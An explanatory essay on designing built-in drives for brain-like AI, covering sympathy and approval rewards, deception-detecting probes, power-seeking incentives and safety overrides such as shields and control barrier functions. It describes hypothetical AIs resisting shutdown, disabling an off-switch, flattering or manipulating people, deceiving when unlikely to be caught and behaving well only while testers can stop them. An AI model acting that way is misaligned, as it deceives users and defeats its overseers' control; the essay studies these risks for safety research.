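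*Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* offers some independent support for the idea that a simple learning mechanism with well-structured input may be enough to learn gaze following. Infants followed gaze more accurately along one axis, horizontal or vertical, than along the other. A learning robot had predicted this difference, while theories based on babies understanding other people's intentions had not.

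But hands are an easy target for this method, because they cause visible events that give them away. Successful deception is designed not to.

### Reacting to another person's feelings

For a steering module meant to make an AI care about people, the important learned concepts include what others feel. Byrnes's sketch of how a brain could recognise these concepts begins with innate detectors of people. Circuits in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, a human gait or a touch, and together they switch on a signal he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). An assessor also learns to predict this signal, so the signal can come on even when the person is in another room.

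"My stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" are different thoughts that share some concepts, so an assessor that has learned to predict a cringe from the first will respond weakly to the second. Byrnes calls this faint, involuntary response a *transient empathetic simulation*. It lasts a fraction of a second and doesn't have to lead to kindness, since envy and gloating also depend on it.

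It also ought to disappear. Each time you watch someone else get punched, your own stomach is fine, so the assessor has made an error and should learn to ignore other people's stomachs. The 2024 sketch is largely an attempt to explain why this doesn't happen. Suppose you are talking to Zoe, who is under stress:

1. Seeing Zoe switches on the person signal and draws your attention to her.
2. The signal also briefly turns your attention away from your own bodily sensations. Your concept of stress normally follows what your body feels, but for a moment it is free to follow something else.
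3. The concept takes its state from the rest of your thought, which is about Zoe, so it becomes active because she looks stressed.
4. An assessor has learned from your own experience that this concept goes with real stress, and it sends the stress signal down to the Steering Subsystem. That assessor learns only while you are attending to your own body, so for now its learning rate is zero, and it can't unlearn the connection.
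5. The Steering Subsystem now has two signals it can use, one for a person and one for stress. When both are on, an innate rule can treat the stress as belonging to someone else and respond with concern, or with satisfaction if Zoe is an enemy.

A second assessor can track how Zoe affects you. If she is a bullying boss, an assessor that takes visual concepts as input will learn to predict your stress when she comes down the corridor, even on days when she is cheerful. The Steering Subsystem therefore gets separate information about how the situation feels to you and how it seems to feel to her.

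Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his sketch. He considers the symbol grounding problem, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors solid, feels fairly good about the mechanism for reading another person's feelings, and calls the specific social drives built on it speculative. He hasn't located the person signal in the brain. He finds some alternatives less plausible, such as innate recognition of each facial expression, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But this argument by elimination works only if he has thought of all the alternatives. The mechanism is a hypothesis that fits what neuroscientists know, but no experiment has tested it directly.

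It also has a limit that matters for AI. The Steering Subsystem can use the information that Zoe is stressed because it has its own stress signal. It has no innate signal for saxophones, so the thought that Zoe is looking at one has no direct effect. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. A module copied from this design might therefore respond to the hurt of someone who discovers a lie, but it would have no direct way to respond to a lie that the victim never discovers. Its designers would face roughly the same problem as with the penalty for getting caught.

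### What evolution could specify

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that human values are inaccessible to the genome. Engineers can read every weight in a trained network and still struggle to find its concept of a tree, and the genome has no access to the finished brain at all. On this view, evolution can't have wired fear directly to the thought of death or reward to the idea of having descendants, so many of the things people care about must come from fairly simple innate signals and a great deal of learning.

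Jan Kulveit, the critic who doubted that motives and beliefs can be separated, called this partly right but importantly confused. Long before animals had large brains, evolution had built control systems for growth, feeding and avoiding danger. Evolution could connect the new learning brain to these old systems, so it didn't have to locate goals inside that brain. The connection runs mainly through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. When someone recognises a lion, lower circuits change the state of the body, and the brain senses this change as a feeling. Evolution only has to fix a target such as "not hungry", and the brain learns that bread helps.

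One commenter accepted most of this but asked how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify. Kulveit's account is strongest for needs that the body measured before large brains existed. To explain love, it needs something like the person detectors and attention control in Byrnes's sketch.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller sided with Kulveit. He argued that a theory of human values must fit the whole history of how values evolved, from the earliest animals with complex nervous systems through social primates to early humans. He also cited William James's view that people are intelligent because they have more instincts than other animals. This is a good reason to expect a large and detailed set of innate drives, but it doesn't answer Turner's question of how any of them connects to a concept that evolution could not specify in advance.

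The three disagree mainly about how much the mechanism can specify, and less about the mechanism itself. Nobody in the exchange claimed that a gene points to the concept of death. If Kulveit is right, the brain's solution depends on old regulatory systems in the body that a robot doesn't have. A robot can measure its battery charge and the load on its joints, but those measurements don't help much with recognising grief.

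### Ways to do it in a machine

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) compares ways to give a fixed module access to concepts of human emotion. The way most faithful to biology is to give the machine internal states that work like human feelings. The machine would form concepts of these states and apply those concepts to people by the steps described for Zoe. Engineers would have at least one advantage over evolution, because existing software recognises faces and speech far better than a brainstem does.

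How designers set these detectors would help determine whom the machine cares about. The machine may not care about some people at all if the detectors are too strict, and it may spend resources on the welfare of objects such as teddy bears if they are too loose. Byrnes would tune them to detect people, so the machine's treatment of animals would depend on what people want. This would build a large moral decision into a classifier's settings, and people who think animals matter in their own right would have reason to object.

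Byrnes suspects that it doesn't make sense for designers to write the emotion concepts by hand instead. A list of emotions is easy to write, but a concept of grief is useful only through its links to other things, such as funerals, voices and empty chairs, and the machine has to learn those links.

Byrnes currently leans towards finding the concepts after training. The machine is trained on many videos of people and learns its own concepts for predicting them. Programmers then use *interpretability* tools, which relate a network's internal activity to things people can understand, to find the concept of sadness and connect it to the steering module. A label supplied by a human replaces the crude innate signal. But this works only for concepts the programmers can identify, and Byrnes notes that nobody has a complete working model of human emotions to guide the search.

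An earlier proposal by Byrnes, which he described as mediocre, needed only one label. He compared the approach to hearing an idol praise the moon and from then on finding any thought that involves the moon more appealing, whether it is about stargazing or joining a space programme. Programmers would find the units that represent "human flourishing" in a trained machine and assign those units a very high value. The machine would then judge each plan partly by how strongly the plan activated that concept.

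Programmers could find the units by checking which become active when a character in a video says the words "human flourishing". Those units might instead represent someone saying the words, or someone saying them in a video, so the programmers would have to check what else activates them. Byrnes chose human flourishing over "I am being sincerely helpful" partly because a video can show people flourishing, whereas an observer can't tell from a machine's actions whether it is sincere. Programmers would also have to make the change after the machine has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. Byrnes had no strong reason to think the result wouldn't be good, but he didn't claim that it would be.

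In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a more automatic method he calls *proxy matching*. It starts with a crude innate detector, as in imprinting. Once the learner has developed, the system finds the learned concept whose activity correlates best with the detector's output, attaches value to that concept, and stops relying on the detector. If a simple face detector is right 80% of the time, the best match might be the learner's much more accurate concept of a person.

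This matching can pick the wrong concept, because a detector best matches the concept of whatever sets it off. If the detector also responds to dolls and posters, "face-shaped thing" will match it better than "person". Thought Assessors have the same problem because they also learn to predict the signal rather than what its designer meant by it. As with the coin in the video game, designers would need training cases that distinguish the signal from its intended meaning.

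### How reliably tools can find a concept

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to detect deception from a language model's internal activity. They tested it in situations unlike its training examples, including one where the model hid insider trading. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers considered probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

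Those figures are impressive for such a simple tool, but a steering module would apply the probe all the time, and deception may be rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that caught 97% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones would flag 97 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones. About nine in ten penalties would fall on honest responses. Designers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss more deceptive responses.

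A probe also finds a concept in only one version of a network. This is less of a problem for a language model with frozen weights than for the continually learning machines Byrnes expects, whose concepts can change after someone has labelled them. In his 2026 revision of the brain-like AGI series, he lists continual learning, the size of the networks and commercial pressure to move fast among the unsolved obstacles to relying on interpretability alone.

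## Which dispositions to build in and how they compete

Even if a steering module received a perfect signal of when someone is sad, designers would still have to decide whether the machine should comfort the person, leave them alone or take pleasure in their sadness. Researchers have suggested several dispositions to build in, but only some of the suggestions come with a mechanism.

### Mammalian emotions, mothers and submission

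Sarma and Hay start from Panksepp's seven emotional systems and divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. They suggest that some apparent conflicts of value may hide compatible wants. For example, if one friend asks for Indian food because she wants spice and another asks for Italian because he wants noodles, Thai would suit both. An AI that already knew about such underlying wants might need fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while it learned.

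In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay treated the same systems as internal rewards, possibly with curiosity added. They suggested working with simulated animals, starting with a worm that has 302 neurons. Researchers could check, for example, whether some species are more prone to addiction than others and whether an extra module would protect them. But neither paper gives a mechanism. For care, neither specifies what should trigger the reward or how large it should be.

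The papers also don't clearly separate using the list to help a robot understand human emotions from using it to give the robot emotions of its own. A robot may need to know about rage to understand why its owner slammed a door, but hardly anyone wants a robot that feels rage, which in Panksepp's scheme can bring a sense of triumph when it leads to victory. Sarma and Hay imagine an AI built around a "core mammalian goal structure", yet they also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself. Fear, one of the seven systems, is hard to reconcile with that principle.

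Hinton's proposal amounts to picking one item from the list, the care system, which Panksepp links to tenderness towards loved ones, especially offspring. Hinton made it at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton said companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive, because much smarter systems would find ways around any control. He wanted them to build in "maternal instincts" so that AI would still care about people once it was more powerful than they were. He offered no mechanism either, saying it wasn't clear to him how to do that technically.

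Hinton argued that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is a good argument, since a machine that cares about people can foresee that they would suffer if it stopped caring. But a machine would have the same reason to protect a flawed version of care, such as one that extends only to its owners. Hinton has since sounded less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, citing the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026 he questioned whether a protective disposition could persist in a system that can change its own code.

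Hinton's comparison of a superintelligence to a mother has another gap. He noted that mothers have social pressure as well as instincts to care for their babies. Other adults can notice a neglected baby and step in, but no one could step in if a superintelligence neglected people.

LeCun responded to Hinton in August 2025 by naming two dispositions he would build in as high-level guardrails: submission to humans and empathy. Both would be terms in the fixed cost that his planner minimises, but he hasn't published a function that scores either one. They can also conflict. If an owner tells the kitchen robot to ignore a crying child, obeying would satisfy submission but not empathy, and the weights on the two terms determine what the robot does.

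### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has the most detailed proposal. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes the circuit he sketched for responding to other people's feelings and sorts its rewards into four kinds, depending on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
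|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

All four can also respond to an imagined situation. You can feel bad about a friend who is ill in another country, or feel good when you realise that a remark that puzzled you an hour ago was a compliment.

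Byrnes would fix an AI's setting at "friend", which leaves out the enemy row. He doesn't think this would make the AI a pushover, because sympathy for a bully's victims and ordinary planning are reason enough to stop the bully. He sees little use for the other social drives. As for the suggestion that AI should love humanity, he thinks the principles that produce companionate love in the brain don't differ in any interesting way from those behind sympathy and approval. If he is right, building in Hinton's maternal instinct would take much the same engineering as building in sympathy and approval.

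Sympathy is the more straightforward of the two remaining rewards, but *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that it would be dangerous by itself. It creates a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, which a very capable machine could satisfy by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Sympathy gives people some motive to do milder versions of this, such as slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink or taking over a task that someone finds meaningful because it is hard. A robot with this reward might take the spade away from a grandfather who loves digging his garden but groans while he does it.

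Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is why people mostly don't do things like drug a friend's drink. Other friends would condemn it, and imagining their reaction feels bad even if they will never know. Over time, this leads people to take pride in being a certain kind of person and to respect what others want as well as how they feel.

The same reward can produce flattery. An assistant that wants its user to be pleased with its answer has a reason to say what the user wants to hear, whether or not it is correct. One that wants the user to be pleased in the long run has a reason to change what pleases the user. In Byrnes's extreme case, a superintelligence brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so they can feel more adoration than any human ever has.

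He would build in Approval Reward by having the machine work with real people who react to what it does. For example, a person might give it a problem and say "great!" when it finds the answer. Programmers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval counts, but the machine might still earn that approval in the wrong way.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

Byrnes describes two ways to become proud of a trait, with the example of Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur. On the *person-first* route, people Bob admires think knowing about wine is impressive. He notices that they like him more when he talks about it, and he comes to feel proud of his knowledge even when he is alone. On the *desire-first* route, Bob loves drinking wine, so he admires other wine enthusiasts. Because he wants the approval of people he admires, he takes pride in being like them.

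To make a machine honest by the person-first route, programmers could pick an honest person, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, and make the machine want Hugh's approval. But the machine could learn to value the approval itself, because every occasion when Hugh approves involves him expressing approval, while only some involve honesty. Coming across as honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the machine comes across. The coin at the end of the level poses the same ambiguity, but here the training signal favours the wrong goal whenever Hugh is mistaken.

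Byrnes prefers the desire-first route and would start from a dislike of being confused. Any agent with goals has reason to understand its surroundings, so this dislike isn't a moral motive. But a machine that found confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful might come to admire people who explain things clearly, then take pride in doing so itself. It would be honest partly because honesty had become part of its self-image. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way.

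There are good reasons to be cautious about this. Plenty of curious people lie, and Byrnes admits that he may like the plan because it would copy part of his own temperament. He is also unsure how the second route works. He used to think it worked partly because people tend to assume that others share their tastes. If that were the whole explanation, a clever machine would discover the mistake and might then lose its pride in honesty. He now suspects that one thought can activate another without any false belief, which would be more stable, but he hasn't settled the question.

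He also concedes that no engineer starting from scratch would propose such a roundabout method. This may mean that the method will break in unfamiliar conditions, or that simpler methods of the same general kind remain to be found. Nobody has yet built even a small system that acquires a virtue this way.

### Care that misses its target

The machine has to apply its rewards to the right beings, whichever rewards designers choose. Tuning its detectors for faces and voices solves only part of this problem, because sympathy itself gives the machine a motive to avoid triggering those detectors.

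If a friend's suffering feels bad, helping makes the feeling stop, but so does looking away. *Social drives 1* lists other ways to stop it. You can focus on a person's deformities instead of their face, think of them as an automaton, decide that they are an enemy or don't matter, or persuade yourself that they are fine. Reward learning will strengthen any of these habits that brings relief. Looking away is usually much quicker than helping, so a sympathetic machine might not learn to help.

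Byrnes says the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that it feels good to imagine being seen as compassionate, which is an example of Approval Reward. Anxiety can also keep someone's attention on a problem against their will, and love and a general interest in other people may help too. A machine with sympathy but none of these other dispositions might be worse than one with weaker sympathy that they support.

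Designers could block some of the ways a machine might avoid feeling sympathy. Fixing the setting at "friend" would prevent it from treating a victim as an enemy, and Byrnes would also reward it for paying attention to people. But one part of the human mechanism may be unsafe to copy. In his model, the strength of sympathy depends on how much bodily arousal the other person causes, which roughly tracks how much is at stake for you in dealing with them. Few individuals could do a superintelligence much good or harm, so a faithful copy might feel little for anyone. Designers would probably have to set the strength of its sympathy some other way.

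The opposite error is care for things that don't need it. Byrnes gives the real example of Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Whether this was an error depends on whether LaMDA had feelings, and Byrnes takes no position on the similar question about insects. People disagree about which beings need care, so a designer can't just aim for the correct set.

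The boundary can also move after training. Someone who regards bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading an essay or finding that their friends have started to care. Byrnes speculates that until sometime between 1300 and 800 BC, realistic statues in the Near East generally seemed alive to adults, who fed them, dressed them and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, the same innate detectors have supported very different moral circles. In a machine that keeps learning, the boundary could likewise move a long way even if the fixed module stays the same.

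Even care for the right person may favour someone in view over someone out of sight, or relief now over a better result later. Other people can also exploit it. A fraudster could manipulate a sympathetic robot by feigning distress, and a child who learns that it gives sweets in response to tears will soon cry on purpose.

### Good conduct when nobody can object

A drive for approval seems to deter lying only when other people can find out about the lie. Suppose a lie would gain a machine 10 points but lose it 100 if someone caught it. Lying then gives a net gain on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. If the machine becomes so capable that the chance drops to 0.1%, the expected penalty is only 0.1 points, and the designers would have to raise the penalty above 10,000 points to deter the same lie.

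In his 2026 notes, Byrnes argues both sides of whether human decency works like this. On the pessimistic side, he says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed, but only because being caught is plausible. For a superintelligence, being caught might be as absurd as a square circle. People also tend to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others.

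The optimistic reply is that people also care about the opinions of those who can't catch them. Someone may try to live in a way that Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would admire. Nobody gains anything by deceiving or brainwashing a cartoon character, so this motive doesn't lead to power-seeking. Byrnes also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years.

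Byrnes concludes that his own honesty has more to do with protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct than with avoiding detection. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an open disagreement if he is sure he is right. In the example above, this would work like a fixed penalty of, say, 20 points for any lie. The machine would then refuse to lie for a gain of 10 even with no chance of being caught.

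He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the machine develops them in the right way, which is why he cares about the desire-first route. The evidence for this is thin. One man's introspection can't show how he would behave if he could get away with anything, and Lee Kuan Yew still had to deal with larger and stronger countries. A fixed penalty of 20 for lying also won't prevent a lie that gains 30.

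A fear of getting caught could easily pass for good character during testing. Byrnes warns that a ruthless, risk-averse machine would wait until it had a very good plan. It would behave well for as long as testers could stop it.

### Blocked plans and slow detours

Even if approval restrains a sympathetic machine from forcing pleasure on people, the machine is still driven to increase their pleasure and may search for a way that the restraint doesn't cover. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. When designers forbid a plan, a strong planner tends to find the closest plan they forgot to forbid. For example, a care robot that may not sedate an unhappy man without his consent might ask for it every evening until he is too tired to refuse.

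Byrnes worries about a slower version, in which a machine respects social norms at every step but gradually shifts them to accept what it wants. Suppose, for example, that the disapproval an act provokes equals the square of its distance from current custom. One jump of 10 units then provokes 100 units of disapproval. Ten steps of 1 unit provoke only 10 in total, provided custom catches up after each step, and a hundred steps of 0.1 provoke 1. If the machine moves slowly enough, it can shift norms as far as it likes while provoking almost no disapproval.

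The reply is that a machine that cares about being a good influence can notice that its small steps add up and object to the pattern. Human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AI could plan ahead. In the calculation, this means penalising each act according to its distance from the original custom. The last step alone then carries a penalty of 100, so moving slowly doesn't reduce the total. But the same rule would penalise moral progress, a dilemma for any lasting set of values.

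Byrnes also has a more general argument that the problem is solvable. If Sympathy Reward is overwhelmingly strong, the machine forces pleasure on everyone, and if it is extremely weak, the reward has no effect. Some range of strengths in between should let it affect behavior without overriding everything else. He accepts that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

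The range of sympathy strengths that give good behaviour may also depend on how powerful the machine is. Suppose the machine scores each option by adding s times a person's pleasure to an approval score, where s is the strength of its sympathy. An ordinary life gives the person 2 units of pleasure and has an approval score of 0. Forcing a drug on them gives 10 units but has an approval score of −20. The machine chooses the drug when 10s − 20 is more than 2s, which happens when s is above 2.5. Suppose also that helping someone up after a fall adds 2 units of pleasure and takes the machine 1 point of effort, so it helps only if s is above 0.5. The machine then behaves well in both cases if s is between 0.5 and 2.5.

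Now suppose the machine invents a drug that gives 102 units of pleasure. It will use the drug whenever s is above 0.2, so any machine with enough sympathy to help someone up will also drug them. Designers who tested the machine before the invention would have found a safe range for s that no longer exists. They could avoid this by capping how much pleasure counts or by making disapproval grow with the size of the intervention, but either way they would have to design the balance for abilities the machine doesn't have yet.

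Most humans have both sympathy and a wish for approval, yet don't force pleasure on others, which offers some reassurance. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue answers that human culture may be slowly heading that way. Byrnes himself thinks the problem is solvable in principle but could well occur in practice.

### Why ordinary drives push towards power

Kindness can make a machine seek power, because a machine that controls more can help more people. Drives unrelated to people, such as the distaste for low batteries in LeCun's robot, can have the same effect. Suppose the robot's steering module gives it 1 point for each day it stays charged, and each day there is a 1% chance that the family switches it off for good. The robot would earn about 100 points on average, but about 3,650 if it disabled the switch and ran for ten years.

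Weakening the drive doesn't help by itself. At half a point a day, disabling the switch still totals 1,825 points, compared with 50 for leaving it working. To change the choice, another disposition must count against disabling the switch by more than the difference between the totals.

Pain avoidance works similarly. A robot that finds strain on its joints unpleasant has a reason to keep away from technicians who might test them, and to prefer places where nobody can push it. Curiosity gives a machine reasons to want more computing power, more instruments and fewer restrictions on its experiments. These drives don't require hostility to people, and a weak robot would have few ways to act on them.

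Leaving such drives out may not be enough. Hinton told the Las Vegas conference that any smart AI, whatever its purpose, will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that this wasn't what people meant. But even the smarter AI would still need to stay switched on long enough to carry out the instruction.

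Leaving drives out still has some benefit. A robot that wants a charged battery only so that it can finish the dishes has no reason to secure more power once the dishes are done, while a robot with built-in hunger always does. The benefit is smaller for a machine with a large, open-ended task, which may never reach a point where it needs nothing more.

Leaving out an emotion may also impair sympathy. In Byrnes's account, people recognise a feeling in someone else partly by having a faint version of it themselves, so a machine that can't feel pain or fear might fail to respond to them in others. He raises the same concern about spite, which he would otherwise like to omit. Designers might have to include such emotions at very low strength or only during training. Alternatively, they could leave them out and use interpretability tools to label the concepts directly, but only if the tools are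 reliable enough.

### Obeying people or caring about them

An obedient machine does what people tell it to do, while a caring one tries to do what is good for them. They often behave alike but differ when an order is harmful. An obedient robot will carry boiling water past a toddler if its owner insists, and it will also obey a thief who has the owner's password. A caring robot may refuse to carry the water, but it may also refuse to be switched off if it thinks the family would be worse off without it.

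Hinton wants AI that cares about people. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He doesn't claim that this would keep people in charge. In September 2026, he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its mission required it, and that a much smarter one would often take control simply because that is how to get things done.

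Some of Hinton's colleagues object to this. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way, and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values. Li's objection is a strong one against a machine that decides what is best for everyone, but it doesn't address Hinton's claim that people won't be able to control a machine that doesn't care about them.

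LeCun wants to build in both submission to humans and empathy, with people setting the objectives. Submission would protect people from a machine with mistaken ideas about their welfare, and empathy might protect them from careless orders. The combination is sensible for a household robot, whose owner can correct it, but LeCun hasn't explained which disposition should take priority when they conflict. Sarma and Hay want a machine that serves human values, but it would infer those values from behaviour instead of taking orders.

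Byrnes rejects obedience as the main aim for a very powerful machine. An assistant that wants immediate approval will flatter, and one that wants eventual approval may manipulate. He thinks even sincere pride in being helpful would lead to some flattery, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing someone who is wrong. He would prefer a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", a machine that wants to work out what is true and tell people, whether or not they like it.

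Byrnes assumes in his notes that one group has built brain-like AGI, that others will do so within a year or two, and that efforts to stop them have failed. The first group's machine would have read-only access to books and websites, think about how to protect the world from an out-of-control superintelligence, and discuss the options with people. It would need human-like social drives to understand what people care about, but people would make the decisions. Byrnes considered giving the machine one well-defined engineering problem instead, but he couldn't think of one whose solution would be enough to protect the world. He also considered letting the machine solve the whole problem by itself, which would require much more confidence in its values.

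He says he hates his favourite plan and expects it to fail, though less badly than the others. A machine that cares too much about the future may escape and act on its own conclusions, while one that cares too little won't concentrate on what matters. He thinks a balance is possible because some people seem to manage it.

One commenter proposed a risk-averse machine that works for payment, arguing that it would prefer a small certain reward to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical in which the machine has three options. It can rebel, with an even chance of getting everything it wants or being crushed by a rival AI. It can give flattering advice, which earns $500 today but doesn't stop the rival. Or it can give honest advice, which stops the rival only if people follow it. Valuing the certain $500 highly makes the machine less inclined to rebel, but also more inclined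 to flatter. It would prefer honest advice to rebellion only if the chance that people will follow the advice is above 50%. The commenter disputed these numbers and argued that every company could cheaply train its machines to be risk-averse, so there might be no dangerous rival.

Byrnes thinks people may well ignore good advice, especially if it calls for drastic action. A machine could first earn their trust by making accurate forecasts or proving theorems. It could also become extremely persuasive, but then people would have no easy way to tell whether it had convinced them because it was right.

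## Overrides that act directly on behaviour

Unlike built-in dispositions such as sympathy, an override changes a machine's behaviour without changing its goals. In the earlier example, a force sensor in the kitchen robot's wrist cuts power to the motors when the hand presses too hard on something soft. A large enough saving in time can outweigh a guardrail term in a planner's cost function, but no saving can outweigh the cutoff, because the robot never weighs one against the other.

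### Reflexes and reactive layers

The brain has many overrides of this kind. *Two subsystems* compares them to what programmers call business logic, the parts of a program that carry out specific practical rules, such as attaching the right form to a California tax return. The brainstem has similarly specific rules for which muscles to contract and which hormones to release when vomiting, and for producing goosebumps in the cold. These rules don't need the cortex, and some take priority over it. You can decide to hold your breath, but eventually the urge to breathe overrides that decision, and if you faint first, your brainstem restarts your breathing.

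Roboticists have copied this layering. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control* (Moulin-Frier, Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot with a body and three layers of control that run in parallel. The body, or somatic layer, includes sensors, motors and internal variables such as energy and safety. The reactive layer uses built-in reflexes to keep those variables in range. The adaptive layer learns to recognise situations and predict their value, and the contextual layer handles memory, goals and plans.

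The reflexes let the robot function before it has learned anything, and the behaviour they produce gives the adaptive layer its first experience to learn from. A robot that turns towards its charger by reflex, for example, can learn what the charger looks like and later plan a trip to it. But plans from the top layer also adjust behaviour lower down, so a reflex doesn't automatically override a conflicting plan. Designers who want it to do so have to add a priority rule, such as one that makes a reflex replace any other motor command whenever the safety reading falls below a limit.

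### A simple controller in reserve

Long before large neural networks existed, engineers wanted to use control software that was too complicated to verify. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex, which runs two controllers side by side. One is complex and normally drives the machine. The other is a backup, simple enough for engineers to prove that it will keep the machine safe if it takes over while the machine's state is within a certain region. A decision module checks the state many times a second and switches to the backup before the machine can leave that region.

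The proof holds whatever faults the complex controller has, so the controller can be a neural network. But it holds only if the engineers modelled the machine correctly, the sensors are accurate to within a known error, and the switch happens in time. The complex controller must also be able to act only through the decision module, so the proof would not cover a learner that could rewrite the module's code or do harm by sending an email.

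Suppose a learned controller is driving a delivery vehicle at 10 m/s towards a wall, and the backup controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². A vehicle moving at speed v and decelerating at a needs v²/2a to stop, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. The override must therefore act while at least 10 m remain. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 m, a reading of 12 m may mean a true distance of 10 m, so the override must act by the time the sensor reads 12 m. If checking the state and applying the brakes take 0.3 seconds, the vehicle covers 3 m in that time, and the threshold rises to 15 m.

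The override brakes regardless of the learner's reason to keep going, which may be an excellent one. It also relies on the road allowing the vehicle to brake at 5 m/s². On a wet surface that allows only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 20 m to stop, and if it starts braking with 10 m left, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The designers could assume the worst surface and always start braking at 20 m, which is safer but makes the vehicle slow and annoying on dry days.

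### Shields that plan ahead

A Simplex system needs a backup controller that can take over completely, whereas a *shield* can intervene in single actions and leave the rest to the learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that either comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, or comes after the learner, checks each chosen action and replaces only the unsafe ones.

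The designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Two of the paper's examples are that a water tank must never fall below 1 litre and that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which, at each step, the environment moves and the system responds. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does.

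Suppose people draw up to 2 litres from the tank per step, and an opened valve takes one step to start refilling it and then keeps up with any demand. If the learner leaves the valve shut at 4 litres, the level may fall to 2 litres, and then to 0 before any water arrives. The shield therefore has to open the valve at any level below 5 litres. Below 3 litres, it may already be too late. For the same reason, a car has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff.

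A shield guarantees that the system follows the rule during and after training, however slowly the learner improves. The algorithm doesn't need an exact model of the environment, but the model must allow for everything the real environment can do. If somebody draws 3 litres in one step and the model doesn't allow for that, the guarantee no longer applies. The shield also has to stay on after training, because a learner that has always had one may have had no training on what happens when the tank runs dry.

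### Control barrier functions

These shields work with a finite list of states. For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, which measures how far the machine is from danger and limits how fast that margin can shrink. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Let h(x) be positive when the state x is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Under mild conditions, a system that starts safe stays safe if and only if h never decreases at the edge.

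A condition that applies only at the edge gives the controller no reason to slow down on the way there. Some later methods required h never to decrease anywhere, which is too strict, since a vehicle could then never use up any of its spare distance. The modern definition lies between the two. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command to the motors. Then h is a control barrier function if, for every x,

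sup over u of [∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)] ≥ −α(h(x))

The expression in brackets is the rate at which h changes under command u, and "sup" means the highest rate the available commands allow. The function α is strictly increasing and zero when h is zero. The controller must pick a command that keeps the rate at or above −α(h(x)), so the limit on how fast the margin can shrink gets tighter as the edge gets closer.

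For the vehicle, a natural choice of h is the spare distance, d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the wall. If u is the vehicle's acceleration, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a). With α(h) = h, the command must satisfy u ≤ a(h/v − 1), which at 10 m/s gives these limits:

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
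| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

A filter then changes the learner's command as little as possible. At 15 m, for example, it changes a command of −1 m/s² to −2.5 m/s² but leaves a command of −3 m/s² unchanged. Braking therefore builds up gradually from 20 m instead of starting at full force at 10 m.

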